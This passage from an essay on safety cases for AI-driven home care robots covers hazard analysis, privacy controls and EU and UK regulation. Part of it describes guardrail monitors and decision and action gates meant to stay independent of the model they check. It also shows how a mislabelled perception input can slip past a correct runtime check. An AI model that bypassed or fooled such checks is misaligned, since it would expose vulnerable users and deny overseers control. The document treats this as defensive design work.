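Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method produced each one. For finding rare risks, ARGOS scored 7.26 out of 10. The same model without the attributes scored 6.43, and a version prompted to reason through the physics step by step scored 5.29, partly because it kept repeating obvious dangers. Adding detailed knowledge about objects thus helped more than asking for longer reasoning.

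The evidence for the finished requirements is weaker because another language model scored them, and that model had rated the hazard scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did. It gave ARGOS's requirements 7.97 overall, compared with 7.85 when the researchers left out the ISO text. Requirements generated with the ISO text but without the attributes scored 7.28, slightly below the 7.38 for those generated with neither, so a team can't expect good requirements just by giving a model the standard.

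ARGOS focuses on physical hazards, but the approach could extend to ethical ones. Experts could add attributes such as "undressed", "visible from the street" or "unable to leave the room". The software might then combine a video call, normally harmless, with a bathroom and find a threat to dignity. The result would depend on who chose the attributes, so users and carers should help to write them. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts. Nobody has yet shown that its requirements prevent harm in homes.

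### The case for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can cover all these problems. They distinguish *action safety*, such as avoiding collisions, from *decision safety*, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. *Human-centred safety* concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. A collision filter can't detect that handing someone a knife is inappropriate, and a language model that can may react too slowly to prevent a collision.

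They propose monitors that assess the robot's perception, plans and movements, followed by two gates. The *decision gate* can reject a plan or ask the user about it. The *action gate* can change or block a movement just before the robot makes it. Neither gate should share training or parameters with the model it checks, and the model must not be able to bypass them.

The gates also need to work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child enters. A decision gate that forbids hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. In the design that Kim and colleagues prefer, the monitor gives the action gate a larger area to avoid, perhaps one metre around the child instead of 30 centimetres. The robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down further away. The case of the woman in the half-finished nightdress needs the same kind of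 solution.

One alternative is to train the main model to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but it leaves nothing to stop the robot when the model is wrong. This is a good reason to add at least one separate check, but it does not prove that their architecture is necessary. The paper gives examples but no experiments. Kim and colleagues also admit that checks based on large models can be slow and may miss the same problems as the model they monitor.

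Some harm also builds up over many actions that are each acceptable. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, therefore judge whole interactions instead of single responses. In their Grounded Observer framework, one model proposes a response and another checks it against rules, taking into account the conversation so far. The checker can block the response, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They have used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, but say that it can't provide absolute guarantees, because social norms are hard to define and the software may misinterpret the situation. In a care robot, such a check might detect that a reminder, acceptable on its own, is the tenth that morning.

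The four main proposals do different jobs, so a team can combine them.

| | When it works | Best evidence | Main weakness for ethical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | During design | Higher human scores for rare risks | Mostly physical hazards |
| SafeGate | Before and during each task | None of 100 unsafe commands accepted | Seldom asks about ambiguous commands |
| SLEEC@run.time | During operation | 750 of 750 responses matched the rules | Needs the right rules and correct perception |
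| Modular guardrails | During operation | Argument and examples | Independent checks are hard to obtain |

### A complete trace for a home robot

Suppose a woman lives alone with a robot controlled by a general-purpose model. Her daughter phones and says, "Check that Mum's all right." Nobody programmed a function for this. The model's plan is to find the woman and turn on the robot's camera, but she is getting out of the bath. She has agreed to video calls with her daughter only when she is dressed.

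The following trace connects her dignity to a claim in the safety case. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Link | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Nobody sees her undressed without her agreement | Interview with her, without her daughter present |
| Hazard | The robot sends video while she is undressed | Analysis of video calls in each room |
| Rule | When VideoRequested then StartVideo within 1 minute, unless not confirmedDressed, then not StartVideo within 5 minutes | Automated check for conflicts, and her own review |
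| Perception requirement | The robot labels at most 1% of undressed people "dressed" | Specification covering light, skin tone and mobility aids |
| Runtime check | Separate software lets video out only while the label is "dressed" | 1,000 attempts to send video with other labels, all blocked |
| Test result | One undressed person labelled "dressed" in 473 independent encounters | Report from independent testers |
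| Claim | In the tested conditions, the robot sends video in fewer than 1% of encounters with an undressed user | All the evidence above |

The perception software can output "dressed", "undressed" or "unsure". Only "dressed" permits video, so poor light or a partly open door leads to a sound-only call. The runtime check is next to the video output and applies whenever the camera is on, so it works even if the model misinterprets the daughter, produces an unexpected plan or keeps trying after the rule's five-minute ban ends. If the woman has fallen, the robot can still call for help without sending pictures.

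One miss in 473 is just enough to support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But the testers can't reasonably photograph hundreds of undressed strangers in their bathrooms, so they might use actors in close-fitting clothes that match their skin. The safety case then has to state the assumption that the software responds to these actors as it would to undressed people, which is an obvious place for a reviewer to look for a defeater.

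A perception error can cause a privacy violation even when the rule and the runtime check both work correctly. Suppose the robot sees a dressing gown hanging behind the woman and labels her "dressed". The rule now requires video, the runtime check allows it, and her daughter sees her naked. The log records a permitted call with no violation. More tests of the rule or the check would not reveal the fault, because both receive the wrong label. An investigator would need the picture to find the cause, but storing it would invade her privacy again. The robot could instead ask her after each call whether anything had been wrong.

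The 1% limit may also be too high. If 1,000 homes each have one video request a month while the user is undressed, a 1% error rate would expose users 120 times in 12,000 requests a year. The team could have the robot ask aloud before turning on the camera. If the speech software mistakes silence or refusal for agreement in 2% of cases, and its errors are independent of the camera's, users would be exposed two or three times a year.

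In a bathroom, the camera and the speech software would probably not fail independently, because steam blurs the picture while running water drowns out her voice. If the speech software failed in 30% of the cases that the camera got wrong, there would still be 36 exposures a year.

A simpler control is to block video from the bathroom, since a robot can usually identify which room it is in more reliably than it can detect whether someone is dressed. If three-quarters of the risky requests occur there, the camera's errors would affect 30 people a year instead of 120. Adding the spoken question would reduce the expected number to 0.6 a year across all 1,000 homes, assuming independent errors in the other rooms. However, the woman's daughter couldn't see her if she fell in the bath, so the woman should decide whether to block video there.

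## Reviewing, approving and updating the case

The people who write a safety case know what they meant by each claim, so they may not notice where the wording or evidence is inadequate, and someone else has to judge the case. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine each case, and that a registry store the approved versions so that others can compare them. Without such a body, a company can at least appoint reviewers from outside the project whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

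*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies the main hazards in assurance as complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It also gives a reason to spend most of the review near the top of the argument. By their account, no modern aircraft accident has happened because engineers failed to check software against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not addressed the likelihood and danger of a single faulty sensor. In an ethical argument, the equivalent mistakes are a missing hazard, a poor proxy or a group that nobody consulted.

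### A review procedure

A reviewer can work through six steps:

1. *Check the context.* Compare the users, places and tasks in the case with those in the tests and in the company's advertising.
2. *Follow sample traces in both directions.* Start some from an ethical principle and others from a test result.
3. *Look for defeaters.* Write down reasons to doubt each important claim before reading the authors' answers. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to keep answered defeaters in the file, so that reviewers can see which doubts the team has considered.
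4. *Judge confidence at marked points.* Identify the few places where a mistake would undermine the whole argument.
5. *Ask whether the team heard the people affected.* Speak to some of them directly, because minutes show only what the team chose to write down.
6. *Record dissent and residual risk.* Name the person who accepts each remaining risk.

Suppose the maker of a care robot claims that "the robot respects the user's choice about emergency help after a fall". Its evidence is a letter from the company's ethics board and a laboratory report in which the robot obeyed 291 of 300 staged refusals of help (97%).

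The reviewer first finds that 20 employees staged the falls, 15 each, although the robot is for older people with impairments. All nine failures involved the one employee with slurred speech, whose refusals the robot missed 60% of the time. Tracing upward from the test, the reviewer learns that a refusal counted as "obeyed" if the robot made no call during the first minute, the length of the ban in rule R3′. In 80 of the 291 successes, the robot called later although the person had not agreed. The rule permitted these calls, so it had reduced "respects the user's choice" to waiting a minute before calling.

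While tracing the claim downward, the reviewer imagines a woman who refuses help and then loses consciousness. No requirement covers this situation, because the robot checks only once whether she is responsive. The minutes also show that the company consulted the care provider's managers but no users. The table shows how the team might repair the claim.

| | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
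| Claim | The robot respects the user's choice about emergency help | After a clear refusal, the robot makes no emergency call for 30 minutes unless the user changes her mind or stops responding, or a smoke alarm sounds |
| Context | Adults at home | One adult with mild impairments, alone, who chose this setting in advance |
| Evidence | 300 refusals by 20 employees | 59 people with slurred speech and 59 without, one refusal each, no misses; separate tests of each exception |
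| Open defeater | None listed | A head injury may leave her unable to make the decision |
| People consulted | Care provider's managers | Nine users, four relatives and two emergency doctors |
| Dissent | None recorded | Three users and one doctor want a call after every fall, so the robot offers that setting |
| Residual risk | "Low" | The robot may miss up to one clear refusal in 20, and a user may die after refusing |
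| Accepted by | Ethics board | A named clinical director at the care provider |

The repaired claim is weaker, but a reader can tell what would prove it wrong. More testing won't remove the open defeater, because people disagree about how confused someone must be before others may overrule her. The clinical director has to explicitly accept the risk this leaves or withdraw the setting.

### Judging confidence

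A reviewer has to judge both how well the system performs and how far to trust that assessment. In GSN, a black square can link a point in the argument to a separate argument about confidence. Habli and colleagues put one where an argument depends on the team having found every hazardous scenario. In the fallen user example, it would be sensible to put squares at the choice of a spoken refusal as the proxy for autonomy, the list of exceptions and the speech tests.

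Small doubts about individual results can add up when a claim depends on several of them. Each group of 59 people supports a detection rate of 95% with 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% doubt. The doubt about whether both results hold could be as high as 10%, and if a claim needed ten such results, it could reach 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend conservative methods of this kind for combining confidence.

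They also want reviewers to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what they already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose the company cites three months without complaints as evidence that users feel free to refuse the robot. The chance of no complaints might be 90% if the claim is true, but 80% even if it is false, because people who feel unable to refuse a robot may also feel unable to complain. A reviewer who was 50% confident in the claim should move only to 53%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. Private interviews by an outsider would be more informative. If they had an 80% chance of finding no pressure when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, finding none would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 80%.

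Such numbers suit uncertainty about facts but not disagreement about values. Two reviewers may accept every test result and still disagree about whether a robot should ever obey a refusal. Averaging their confidence would hide the dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite claim, and separate cases based on different values. The dissenting doctor could write one page arguing that the care robot should call after every fall.

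Bloomfield and Rushby hold that reviewers should accept an argument only if they cannot conceive of new information that would change their judgement. Few ethical claims could meet this standard, because users may come to object to something they now accept. It is more realistic to approve such a claim for a stated period and list what would reopen it.

### Approving the case

An approver should demand stronger evidence the more harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and the harder it would be for people to recover. An annoying reminder schedule is easy to change, so a provider might try out a schedule in 20 homes on limited evidence. Nobody can reliably get back a video of a woman getting out of the bath once it has been shared, so the video controls need much stronger evidence before the first installation.

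The approver can also attach conditions, such as limiting the number of homes or having a support worker confirm each call. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short *sentencing statement* explaining to those who deploy the system why, and under what conditions, they should trust it. For the care robot, the woman and her daughter could read one page in plain language about the 30-minute setting, the refusals that the robot may miss and the unresolved question about head injuries.

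### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the closest legal equivalent of a combined argument about ethics and safety. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products and AI for listed uses such as recruitment. *Providers* develop these systems or put them on the market, and *deployers* use them.

The risk management duty in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk must be judged acceptable. Providers must keep reviewing all this throughout the system's life.

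This duty puts ethics and safety in the same process, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It probably wouldn't cover the loss of a user's daily care visits. The article also doesn't specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or require that risk to be divided fairly. It requires a documented process rather than an argument, although providers must separately write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. A safety case could form part of that documentation.

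Some deployers must complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change.

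The duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and to users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance. It covers only the listed uses, and excludes critical infrastructure. A council would therefore not need an assessment for a care robot that counts as high-risk only because it is a product. Deployers must consider the provider's information about risks, but they don't have to connect the assessment to a safety argument. Consulting stakeholders is also optional. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders".

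The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in its 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for the listed uses, including the rights assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards to follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

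The Omnibus also lets deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, but that assessment may not mention who is likely to be injured or treated unfairly. Two other provisions help reviewers obtain evidence. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request a company's documentation through the market supervisor. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers, including suppliers of general-purpose models, that specify the information and technical access the providers need to comply.

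### Machinery in Europe

A home robot is likely to count as machinery unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks to health and safety and to keep a technical file. The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

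In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague and doesn't brake. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. They fear that workers will lack protection until the new requirements arrive, and that those requirements will be weaker.

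The transfer does not by itself lengthen the wait, because the Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's rules for other products until August 2028. The concern about weaker requirements is more serious. The Commission has to add "health and safety requirements" that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its risk management duty. It could carry over the references to fundamental rights or treat them as outside the scope of a machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* similarly concludes that how effective the change is will depend on what these future rules contain.

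Even under the AI Act, a purely ethical failure would not make a component of a product high-risk. The revised definition of a "safety component" concerns danger to people's health and safety or to property. Software that stops a robot filming an undressed woman would probably not qualify, because its failure would humiliate her but not endanger her health. The duty to consider fundamental rights therefore applies to a product only if its AI also raises a safety concern.

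### British defence and automated vehicles

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive on the British armed forces' use of AI. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the directive's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936 also covers safety and assurance.

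The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit for applying the principles. Project teams begin with a short assessment of benefits, ethical risks and possible remedies. The likelihood and impact of a risk determine how senior its owner must be. This establishes who accepts the remaining risk, which the AI Act leaves open. The guidance is meant to complement a project's existing risk management, so teams consider ethics alongside safety but do not necessarily combine them in one argument. The toolkit is not currently public, which limits outside criticism.

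Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail about applicants' evidence to regulations, but it makes it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. This gives reviewers some protection against a selective safety case. The Act links ethics to safety only weakly. For example, it covers the needs of older and disabled passengers in a separate part, on permits for passenger services.

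| Rule | Main requirement | Link between ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: risk management | Documented process | One process for safety and fundamental rights |
| AI Act: rights assessment | Document | Uses the provider's risk information, but needs no safety argument |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and technical file | Depends on requirements due by August 2028 |
| JSP 936 | Process for governance and assurance | Ethical assessment complements existing risk management |
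| Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation against a safety standard | Mostly separate |

None of these rules clearly requires a single argument linking ethical principles to test results, but a buyer can require one. For example, a council ordering 200 care robots could make such an argument a condition of the contract, along with access for its own reviewers.

### Evidence on safety cases

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had treated it as a paper exercise. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that safety cases can become bureaucracy that does little to improve safety.

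Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued more broadly in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. Habli and colleagues also cite Leveson and two later publications for the objection that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective. They accept that organisations adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

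They reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about risk as well as a document, and that paperwork without this mindset will fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* responds similarly to critics of safety cases for frontier AI. One of them, Greenblatt, thinks such cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper answers that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that a file which only confirms a decision is "paper safety". Bloomfield and Rushby answer the charge of bias with defeaters, counter-cases and a test of whether the evidence also fits the opposite claim.

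These techniques are a better answer than appealing to the right mindset, because if supporters blame every failure on people using safety cases badly, no accident could count as evidence against the method. But a defeater is only useful if its author wants to find a flaw, since a team can otherwise fill a list with doubts that are easy to refute.

Researchers could directly test whether a structured argument helps reviewers find faults. They could plant the same faults in two files about one product, one with a structured argument and the other with only the usual reports, and count how many faults comparable groups of reviewers find in each. The faults should include ethical ones, such as leaving out a group of users. The trials of PRAISE and E-LENS did not make this comparison. Until someone does, a regulator has little basis for treating a well-drawn diagram as evidence, and good reason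 to require hazard analysis and tests as well as an argument.

### Whether an ethics argument makes the faults worse

Adding ethical requirements to a safety case could make confirmation bias worse because words such as "dignity" and "respect" leave more room for favourable interpretation than "detects 95% of falls". Teams are also less likely to correct their beliefs after an ethical failure. An aircraft crash leads to an inquiry, but a user who feels humiliated may stop using her robot without complaining, and the staff who wrote the case could then cite the absence of complaints as a success.

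A company can also use an ethics argument for public relations. It could advertise its system as "independently reviewed for ethical acceptability" even if the review covered only one type of home and left several defeaters open, or say that it consulted users without mentioning that half of them objected. A marketing department that plans to quote the result has a reason to press for a broad claim and a friendly reviewer.

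Leaving ethics out would not remove the bias, however, because the company would make the same decisions but not write down its reasons. Reviewers of an ethics argument can also include people with a strong motive to find its faults. The dissenting doctor and the users who want an ambulance after every fall are more likely to challenge the claim than another engineer on the project.

The danger is probably greatest for broad claims with no agreed sign of failure, such as "the robot promotes dignity". It is smaller for a claim that the robot sends no video from the bathroom, which a tester can disprove in an afternoon. A company can reduce the danger by publishing the sentencing statement with its open defeaters and dissent, and by quoting the claim only with its context. It should also pay for some reviewers chosen by the affected groups. If it refuses to publish any objections, readers should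 give its ethical claims little weight.

### Monitoring tied to claims

Approval is based on the evidence available when it is given. Burton and colleagues recommend a reflective and iterative approach to assurance. The operator should therefore link each important claim to something that can be observed while the system is in use, and decide beforehand which result would require the claim to be reviewed again.

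The claim for the care robot is that it detects at least 95% of clear refusals. Its log would record a missed refusal as agreement, so a support worker could contact the user after each fall and ask what she had wanted. If the claim were true and the errors were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of three or more misses in the first ten refusals. The operator could set that as the threshold for withdrawing the claim. It should still investigate the first miss, since one overridden refusal may reveal a fault that would take months to confirm by counting misses.

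Other events should reopen parts of the case even if the figures look good.

| Trigger | Example | What to review | Action in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Supplier replaces the speech model | Detection of refusals in each group | Keep the old version in control |
| New users | Provider offers the robot to people with advanced dementia | Context, and whether a refusal still represents autonomy | Don't install it in their homes |
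| Change in a user | A stroke affects her speech | Whether the evidence still covers her | Have a person handle calls |
| Incident | Robot calls an ambulance after a clear refusal | Speech model, rule and software | Have a person confirm each call |
| Changed norms | Users object to recordings that they accepted at launch | Consultation and severity ratings | Turn recording off by default |

Legal triggers are narrower. Under the amended AI Act, a company that lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk system before the new requirements applied can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, but a change in users or public opinion does not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that waited for a legal trigger could therefore leave an outdated ethical claim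 in place for years.

Software can help keep a case up to date. In an American defence research programme, Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop tools that store documents as data and feed new results into an assurance case. When a speech model is replaced, such tools could identify the claims that depend on it and mark them for review.

No tool can detect from test results that users have changed their minds about what is acceptable, so the operator has to ask them, perhaps once a year. The operator should include people who sent the robot back, because those who kept it are more likely to be satisfied and their answers alone would make the claim look stronger than it is.
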